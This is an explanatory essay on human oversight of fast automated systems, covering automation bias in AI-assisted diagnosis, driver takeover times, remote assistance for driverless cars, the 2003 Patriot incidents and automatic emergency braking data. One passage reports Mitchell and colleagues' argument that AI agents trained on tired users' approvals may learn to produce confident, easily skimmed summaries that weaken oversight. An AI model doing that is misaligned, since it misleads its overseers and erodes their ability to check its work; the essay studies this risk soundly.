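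Sterz and colleagues summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, because the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. This helps explain why a bad approval arrangement is unfair as well as unsafe. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that oversight can create an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

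People may notice when they have no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than the others and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment concerns how responsible people feel, not how well they prevent crashes.

The conditions have to be checked for each kind of error. The rescuer with a defibrillator has the causal power to withhold a shock, and has epistemic access to the bystander's hand but not to the heart rhythm. The conditions are harder to apply as a pass mark, because they set no numerical threshold for "sufficient" knowledge. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors catch enough of an AI's errors has to measure how many they catch.

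### Automation bias and a failing machine

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites older research in which experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule 33 to 48 per cent of a computer's incorrect advice. The usual explanation for such results is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

A newer trial tested what happens when an AI system that starts out accurate becomes less reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) describes the 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The participants read that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation,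 but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that they became less reliable with each block of ten recordings.

| Block | Correct advice | Participants' accuracy with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, participants did worse than they would have done by copying the AI every time, because they rejected some of its correct proposals. In the last block, all the advice was wrong and participants were 58 per cent accurate, so they ended up agreeing with wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, close to the old mammogram figures. They would have made some of those mistakes without the AI, but not all of them.

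Most participants also did not realise that anything had changed. Only 12.5 per cent mentioned declining reliability afterwards, and 37.5 per cent did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so the trial gives no reason to think more time would have solved the problem.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound and rate their confidence before they saw the advice. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, is meant to keep people from anchoring on the machine's answer. It did not help overall. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52 per cent, while the group that saw the advice straight away scored 65 per cent.

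Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, unaided accuracy held steady across the blocks, but confidence in those unaided judgements fell, and fell sooner than trust in the AI.

The trial's blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so they cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice. In practice, an AI system would rarely fall to zero accuracy, and physicians would have other information about the patient and less time. The last block is therefore weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but the trial as a whole does not support relying on it.

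Other evidence on the order of advice is mixed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research at Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic error among medical students. Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice may make people less deferential without making them much better at finding errors.

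### Making approval work better

Defenders of human approval can reply that these experiments tested it under poor conditions. In the heart-sound trial, participants judged from the same recording as the machine, received no training for the oversight role, and had to check every case.

The argument for independent information is the strongest. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader adds safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases and a doctor in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both fail in 1 case in 100. If both tend to miss the same faint murmurs, so that the doctor misses 60 per cent of the cases the machine gets wrong, both fail in 3 cases in 100.

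The approver should therefore have a separate source of information, such as examining the patient or phoning the train driver, just as a backup alarm needs its own sensor.

The evidence for training depends on what the training is for. A 15-minute lecture cut the time to shock with a defibrillator from 81 seconds to 57, averaged over both models, but it taught people to carry out a known task, and detecting a machine's errors is a different skill. Schlicker and colleagues found that allowing for participants' work experience did not change their conclusions, which suggests that medical expertise alone does not give people that skill. They did not test training in the oversight role itself, and they list it among the topics for future research.

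Fewer approval requests would leave more attention for each one. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. A controller facing a stream of routine proposals has a similar problem, although marking is not a life-safety function.

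A machine can make fewer requests by asking only when it is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. The machine goes ahead if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. Researchers have shown that, for certain tasks, people choose more accurately from such a set than from all possible answers.

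The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble those engineers used to calibrate the model. A degraded model may give a wrong answer with high confidence, without triggering a request for human review. Reducing requests therefore removes human review from some of the cases in the heart-sound trial that most needed a second opinion.

Someone who sees many more cases can catch that kind of decline. If an AI system is 96 per cent accurate, a hospital that compares 1,000 of its results with confirmed diagnoses should find about 40 errors. If accuracy falls to 90 per cent, it should find about 100, which is far outside normal variation. A doctor who reads 20 cases would see the expected number of errors rise from about one to two, and could easily dismiss the change. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, while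 Gaube and colleagues treat such monitoring as a separate layer of oversight.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators to have medical AI evaluated with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of its work once it is in use. He argues that this would extend care to places with too few doctors, where requiring approval can mean no treatment at all. But auditors would find a failing system only after it had made decisions about real patients. That may be acceptable for a screening test that doctors will repeat, but much harder to accept for a drug dose that nobody can take back.

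## Human supervision with the power to stop the machine

When a machine has to act before anyone could approve, designers often let it act and give a person the power to stop or correct it. The advantage of this arrangement, called a human on the loop, is that the person's slowness does no harm as long as the machine is right. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 protective actions and 10 of them are wrong. Requiring approval would delay all 1,000 to catch the 10, whereas under supervision the 990 correct actions go ahead without delay.

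The argument holds only if the supervisor notices the error, understands it, acts before it does harm, and leaves the system safer than before, all in the same event. These four conditions are similar to those Sterz and colleagues give for effective oversight. If each is met nine times in ten when the earlier ones have been met, the supervisor corrects about 66 per cent of the machine's errors. If the machine is so fast that the supervisor acts in time only once in five, the share falls to 15 per cent.

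### How speed defeats each premise

A supervisor who glances at a display for one second in every ten will certainly see a fault that lasts a minute, but a two-second fault will overlap with a glance only about 30 per cent of the time.

Even a supervisor who sees the machine act may not have time to understand why. When a car brakes hard for no visible reason, the driver cannot tell at first whether the camera system mistook a shadow for a pedestrian or detected a child the driver missed.

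Suppose a car's automatic braking activates falsely and slows the car from 50 km/h at 8 m/s². The car will stop in 1.7 seconds. The driver can override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but if that takes 1.1 seconds, about the average time drivers need to brake for an unexpected object, the car will already have slowed to 18 km/h and the car behind may have hit it.

An override can also be quick but wrong. If there really is a child ahead, pressing the accelerator sends the car towards them. The less time drivers have to check, the more their overrides depend on guesswork, and a wrong guess cancels a correct activation.

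Supervision is more promising when harm builds up slowly or the machine's action is easy to reverse. A nurse who sees that a pump has stopped an opioid unnecessarily can restart it a few minutes later, and the patient will probably have suffered nothing worse than some extra pain.

### Taking back control of a car

Automated driving provides some of the best measurements of how fast a supervisor can return to manual control. Conditionally automated cars usually rely on learned models to interpret the road, and the driver may do other things until the car issues a takeover request. Researchers mostly study these takeovers in simulators, using scripted automation instead of a real driving system.

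Takeover time has several definitions, which makes results hard to compare. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines it as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. The time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between scenarios, so it is a poor measure of how hard the takeover is.

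Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 75 metres. The averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations, when the request came with a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a phone or looking at another task slowed them down. When the average was longer, individual times also varied more, so in those conditions a system that allows only the average time falls further short of what the slowest drivers need.

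People take much longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers under these conditions on a simulated motorway, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of the delay was probably voluntary, because a driver who can wait will finish a sentence or check the mirrors first.

*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings to take over of 5 and 7 seconds and found that drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally controlled the car worse. Drivers also need time to steer steadily after they take the controls. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their steering, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about a kilometre.

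Evidence is mixed on whether drivers take over better when they know what is happening around them. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), more aware drivers put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but in complex situations they did not always take over sooner. Several studies also found no clear improvement in the takeover itself, measured by sharp acceleration, drifting from the lane or near collisions. Mental load and stress appear to matter more. An interface that shows busy drivers more of the traffic could therefore make the takeover worse if it also adds to their mental load.

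Most of these experiments probably overstate how well human supervisors perform. In a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a distracting memory task while the car drove at 100 km/h. Each participant faced nine takeover requests, each at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. They couldn't predict the exact moment, but they knew the request would come within a minute, whereas a driver on a real motorway might wait months for the first one.

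### Watching for errors that rarely come

Long periods without errors make people worse at noticing them. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step each second and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and did no better in the rest of the two-hour session.

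Reliable automation adds to the problem when the supervisor has other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simulated flying task, a fuel task and an automated engine monitor that sometimes missed faults. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. People who had only the engine monitor to watch did well either way, which suggests that the others missed faults because of how they divided their attention, not because they were unable to see them.

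In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver was supposed to be supervising its learned perception system. Brown (2026) reports in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* that the driver was watching a video on a phone, and that the car gave no prompt to look up while its software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

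Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such arrangements are unfair to the supervisor. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be the abnormal situations nobody planned for. Those need more skill than routine operation, but the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge wrote about process plants with conventional controls. When these were newly automated, they could still draw on operators who had learned by running them manually, but those operators' successors would never have that experience.

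Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes better decisions than a person, faster and from more information, the operator cannot check each one in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who approve a long stream of agent actions stop reading them closely, and people who delegate their work lose the expertise needed to check it. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as success, and the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy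 to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programming, essay writing and chatbots, so it does not measure how fast a pilot or reactor operator loses skill. Their best-known example is reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite unlike handling an emergency. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and its user must keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out.

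Their remedies apply to life-safety work more easily than their evidence does. They recommend regular practice without the machine, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, and deliberate errors that test whether supervisors are still paying attention. A plant could introduce those errors in a simulator, where missing one would harm nobody. But none of these measures gives a supervisor more time once a fast event has begun.

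### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to take over, so their operators employ staff who help remotely. Waymo, the largest American operator, said in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey that its staff answer requests from the car's driving system, which relies heavily on machine learning, and do not watch any vehicle continuously. An exchange usually lasts seconds. Brown, however, presents Waymo as a model of human-on-the-loop design in which staff monitor the vehicles.

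A Waymo car steers, brakes and avoids collisions by itself. Remote assistants might confirm that a road has closed or suggest a path round an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion. According to Waymo, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before anyone answers. The assistants are therefore out of the loop for collision avoidance, but they are effectively in it for some ambiguous situations because the car waits for an answer.

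When an automated car hit a child in Santa Monica, remote staff in Michigan could help with the aftermath but could not have helped with the braking. The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, hit the child and stopped almost at once. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies, and they gave different answers about how much remote staff may do. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if nobody answers their requests, for example by pulling off the freeway. The delays in the table are one-way transmission times from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office.

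| Company | What remote staff can do | Transmission delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Give advice; a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph exists but has only seen use in training | Median 150 ms in the United States, 250 ms from abroad |
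| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a fair concern about Tesla, whose staff can drive the car, although at 10 mph the car moves only 1.3 metres in that time. When remote staff advise the car instead, as Waymo's do, transmission is a small part of the delay. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds. Moving Waymo's Philippine staff to Arizona would save a tenth of a second each way.

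A prompt human answer can still make a car less safe by undoing a correct decision. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

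Markey's office uses the incident to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and it is a good counterexample. The office also asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence, but the NTSB says the assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. The assistant may have seen a poor image or simply made a mistake.

### How many vehicles one person can assist

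Remote assistance is cheaper than a driver in every car only if each assistant serves several vehicles. If 20 vehicles each need one minute of help three times an hour, they create 60 minutes of work an hour, which fully occupies one assistant. But requests arrive at random, so there are several in some minutes and none in others, and the assistant can't recover the idle time. In the standard queueing model, the backlog then grows without limit.

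With 10 vehicles, the assistant is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly around one minute, the average wait before help starts is

W = ρ / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests per minute (0.5), μ is the number the assistant can handle per minute (1), and ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the assistant is busy. The wait is 0.5/0.5, or one minute. It rises steeply as the assistant gets busier:

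| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The last row is an idealisation, because a stopped car makes no further requests while it waits for help. Allowing for this, the average wait with 20 vehicles is about 2.8 minutes and roughly three are stopped at any time, which would still be bad on a busy street.

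Vehicles wait much less when assistants share one queue. If two assistants serve the same 20 vehicles, the average wait is 20 seconds, compared with a minute if each serves a separate group of 10, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Waymo uses a shared pool, with about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. At one minute per request, 70 people can handle 4,200 requests an hour. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose, according to Markey's office.

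A shared pool of remote assistants works because cars usually need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars needed help at once. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing and wait for the reply. If 500 cars each made ten one-minute requests an hour, they would need more than 80 assistants for San Francisco alone.

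Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that requests began to rise well above the usual volume at about 17:00 and that it suspended its service at about 17:55. Between noon and 23:00, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve the rest. Both SFCTA, the county transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) put the number of stalled cars at more than 1,500, but they seem to have counted stops as cars, since only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area.

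The consequences reached people with no connection to the cars. According to SFCTA, officials at a city hearing in March 2026 described an ambulance that lost 40 minutes and Waymo cars that blocked firefighters. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline.

The cars themselves mostly coped with the dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day, and that the company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. The precaution was sensible for a small fleet but became a bottleneck as the fleet grew. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

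Waymo's remedies include an alert when requests about dark traffic signals surge, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. The second remedy lets cars decide more on their own because human help ran short. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of taxis available, which is a more cautious response to the same problem.

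### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Military air defence shows what can happen when supervisors have about a minute or less to question a machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's conventional logic classified objects by programmed criteria such as speed and flight path. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

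*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence Board of Inquiry, 2004) found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at what appeared to be a missile heading for them. The system had electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply. The system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

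The crew had little basis for challenging the classification. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms, and they lacked a wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew were technically in the loop, since they launched the missile themselves. But a person with a minute to decide, one source of information and an apparent threat to their own life is not much of a check on the machine, whether the design requires their approval or only lets them intervene.

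In *Patriot System Performance*, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. Engineers had designed the protocol for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very low rate of misclassification could be fatal.

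The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but the Tornado inquiry gives reason to doubt that involvement alone would have helped. The crew needed better identification of friendly aircraft and a link to other units more than they needed additional controls.

### Work that suits a supervisor

People can still supervise fast machines well when they look at many decisions together, as a hospital does when it audits its AI's results. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and it can draw on data from days or weeks. If a fleet of cars normally brakes falsely 40 times a week and the figure rises to 60, an engineer has good reason to look for a cause, even though most drivers would have had no false activations.

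Human supervisors can also act on repeated faults. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, based on one media report about an incident in Atlanta the month before. According to the NTSB, on 10 December, 79 days after the Atlanta incident, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. That is far too slow to protect the children at any one bus stop, but it can change how thousands of cars behave at later stops. The recall did not end the problem, since the Austin incident happened a month later.

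Supervisors can also withdraw a machine from service if it has a safe state to go to. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. People outside the company sometimes want to make that decision themselves. In *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, Murga (2026) reports that San Diego officials called for more local control after a ban on Waymo cars on California freeways and an incident at a trolley station.

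Withdrawing vehicles early enough is difficult. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged. On 4 July 2026, according to KQED, more than 30 of its cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours. A company could set a limit in advance on the average wait for remote help and take cars off the road when the wait exceeds it. In the staffing example, withdrawing 5 of 15 vehicles cuts the average wait from three minutes to one.

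## When the machine should act without permission

Human approval and supervision don't help much when a danger develops within a second or two. The machine can either warn the person and leave the response to them, or respond by itself, which is called a machine-initiated action. Inagaki and Sheridan compare these options in their model of a driver who has failed to brake behind a car that is slowing sharply.

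### A model of warning and braking

In the model, each encounter on the road is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver either acts (A), here by braking, or does not act (NA). A symbol in quotation marks stands for the computer's judgement, which may be wrong. For example, P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges a situation unsafe when it is unsafe.

The computer checks the traffic first. If it finds danger, it checks the driver, and it steps in only if it also finds that the driver is not braking. With a warning, the driver must then initiate an action (IA). In this notation, the chance that a warning prevents the accident, given earlier as a product of three probabilities, is

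P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

If the computer applies the brakes itself, the last factor disappears:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose the computer is right 99 per cent of the time in each of its two checks, and drivers respond properly to 60 per cent of warnings. Warnings then prevent 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59 per cent, of the accidents, while automatic braking prevents 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. Automatic braking prevents more accidents as long as some drivers ignore warnings or respond too late.

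The computer can also step in when it should not. If it fails to notice that the driver is already braking, it adds braking that may feel a little too strong. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake pedal.

Braking when there is no danger is more serious than a false warning. When the driver is not braking, the probability of false braking is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). If the computer wrongly detects danger in one of every 1,000 safe encounters and correctly detects that the driver is not braking 99% of the time, then 100,000 such encounters produce 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.99, or about 99 false activations. A warning system with the same error rate would give about 99 false warnings. Either error can reduce drivers' trust in the system, but sudden braking can also cause a rear-end crash.

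### Weighing accidents against false activations

Inagaki and Sheridan do not put a value on these harms. The following rule extends their model by adding them. Automatic action is better than a warning if the expected harm it prevents beyond what the warning would prevent is greater than the expected harm its false activations add:

N(U) × P("U"|U) × [1 − P(IA|warning)] × H > N(S) × P("U"|S) × K

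Here N(U) is the number of unsafe encounters in which the driver does nothing, and N(S) is the number of safe ones. H is the harm of an accident, and K is the extra harm of a false activation compared with a false warning. P("NA"|NA) appears on both sides and cancels out.

The answer depends heavily on how common danger is. The table uses the same probabilities as before and 100,000 safe encounters.

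| Unsafe encounters | Accidents prevented beyond a warning | False activations | Automatic braking is better if an accident does more harm than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 99 | About 250 false activations |
| 10 | 3.9 | 99 | About 25 false activations |
| 100 | 39 | 99 | About 2.5 false activations |

In the middle row, false activations outnumber correct ones by about ten to one, but the system is still worth having if most false activations cause a brief jolt and most of the accidents would have injured someone.

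Automatic braking can also wait longer than a warning, because it need not leave the driver time to respond. If waiting reduces the false-danger rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the 99 false activations fall to about 10.

Many cars warn the driver early, when a mistake does little harm, and brake later if the driver has not responded and the danger remains.

### Two assumptions that need testing

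The model assumes that the computer's two checks fail independently, but the result hardly depends on this. If each check is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that both are right ranges only from 98 per cent, if their errors never coincide, to 99 per cent, if they always do.

It matters much more if the computer tends to miss the same dangers as the driver. Darkness or heavy rain, for instance, can hide a danger from both the driver and a camera. Suppose the computer detects 99 per cent of all dangers but only 80 per cent of those that drivers miss. Automatic braking then prevents 79 per cent of the accidents, not 98 per cent. That is still better than the 48 per cent prevented by a warning, but a test on ordinary traffic would have overstated the benefit of automatic braking.

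The model also counts an accident as prevented once the computer brakes. On a dry road, the car in the earlier stopping-distance example needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but if snow reduces its deceleration from 8 to 2 m/s², it needs 48 metres. Engineers can allow for this by multiplying the model's result by the probability that the action works once it starts. If that probability is 70 per cent, automatic braking prevents about 69 per cent of the accidents. The correction for a warning is usually larger because drivers start braking later.

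### Evidence from automatic emergency braking

The largest studies of automatic emergency braking come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for the non-profit MITRE Corporation to analyse. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) linked the equipment records of 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 American states. The fleet includes many versions of the technology, and the study did not compare learned detection with conventional detection.

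The researchers did not know how far each vehicle had travelled, so they used crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind to measure its exposure to traffic. They assumed that a vehicle's own automatic braking does not affect how often it is hit from behind.

| Vehicles | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
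| Without automatic braking | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio was 58 per cent lower for vehicles with automatic braking, but those vehicles were also newer, and their drivers may have differed. After the researchers adjusted for model year, driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors, the reduction was 49 per cent.

Two other studies, both from PARTS, used the same kind of comparison group. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) divided the crashes by severity. An earlier study of 93 vehicle models, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, also measured the effect of warnings alone.

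| System and type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone, all front-to-rear crashes | 16% | 13–20% | Aukema and colleagues |
| Warning and braking, all front-to-rear crashes | 49% | 48–50% | Aukema and colleagues |
| Warning and braking, moderate or worse injury | 55% | 54–57% | PARTS |
| Warning and braking, serious or fatal injury | 42% | 36–47% | PARTS |
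| Pedestrian braking, crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | 9% | 3–14% | PARTS |

The gap between 16 and 49 per cent is the closest thing to a field measurement of what drivers fail to do after a warning. In the model, P(IA|warning) equals the effect of a warning divided by the effect of braking. In the crash figures, that ratio is about a third, well below the 60 per cent in the worked example. The estimate is rough because cars with only warnings may have had older sensors.

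Automatic braking's 49 per cent is also far below the 98 per cent in the example. One reason is that the crash studies count every front-to-rear crash, including those in which the driver was already braking. Another is that the researchers knew only whether a vehicle had the system, not whether it was switched on and working.

The evidence for pedestrian braking is much weaker. The 9 per cent reduction is statistically significant, but the confidence interval is wide, and Aukema and colleagues had not detected any effect. A carmaker therefore cannot use the results for rear-end crashes to show that its car brakes well for pedestrians.

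Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46 per cent in 2015–2017 models and by 52 per cent in 2021–2023 models. It was less effective in the dark, on wet roads and on curves, where sensing or stopping is harder, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for conditions in which automatic braking prevents fewer crashes. In those conditions, vehicles with the system should make up a larger share than usual of the vehicles that still crash. PARTS found this pattern on wintry surfaces, on curves and among older drivers. The pattern fits the concern that the brakes may come on without preventing the crash, but the study shows an association and cannot establish the cause.

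### How often vehicles brake falsely

False braking could make automatic braking look more effective in these results than it is. If it causes other drivers to hit equipped cars from behind more often, the comparison group grows. Suppose the true reduction is 45 per cent and false braking increases hits from behind by 10 per cent. The calculated ratio is then 0.55/1.1, or 0.5, which implies a reduction of 50 per cent.

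PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used mileage records from 8.6 million vehicles and found that those with automatic braking were hit from behind at similar or lower rates per mile travelled than those without it. This is good evidence that false braking does not cause many rear-end crashes across the fleet. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the mileage method gave a 50 per cent reduction in front-to-rear crashes, compared with 48 per cent using the usual comparison group.

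An average can still hide a faulty model, and PARTS does not publish results for individual manufacturers. NHTSA's defect records help fill that gap. The figures below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which covers a Hyundai recall, and from two NHTSA investigations, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* and *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025).

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 100,000 vehicles | Crashes in the reports |
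|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 89 | 4 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | About 295,000 | 475 | 161 | 3 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | About 250,000 | 347 | 139 | 24 |

In a separate investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to false braking.

These figures are not rates of false activation, because many drivers never report a brief jolt and others may report braking that was justified. The truck figures include one report involving a fatality, but the manufacturer, Daimler, told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 miles per hour.

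The truck investigation shows that design makes a difference. NHTSA found that three versions of Daimler's own system failed at similar rates, while another supplier's system on the same truck models had a significantly lower rate of claims. Some false braking may be unavoidable, but Daimler's systems evidently braked falsely more often than necessary.

A rough calculation suggests that automatic braking passes the decision rule for rear-end crashes. Of the equipped vehicles, 115,248 hit the vehicle ahead, and about 226,000 would have done so without the system. If warnings alone would have prevented 16 per cent of those 226,000 crashes, automatic braking prevented about 75,000 more. The four NHTSA records contain 78 crashes in total. They cover different vehicles and certainly miss some incidents, but false braking would have to cause nearly a thousand times as many crashes, of similar severity,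 to cancel the benefit.

### The fighter aircraft that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force had a stronger reason to go beyond warnings, because some of the pilots it wanted to save were unconscious and could not respond to one, so for them P(IA|warning) was zero. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that hard manoeuvres can make pilots black out or lose their sense of direction, and that in combat they can become overloaded or fixated on a target.

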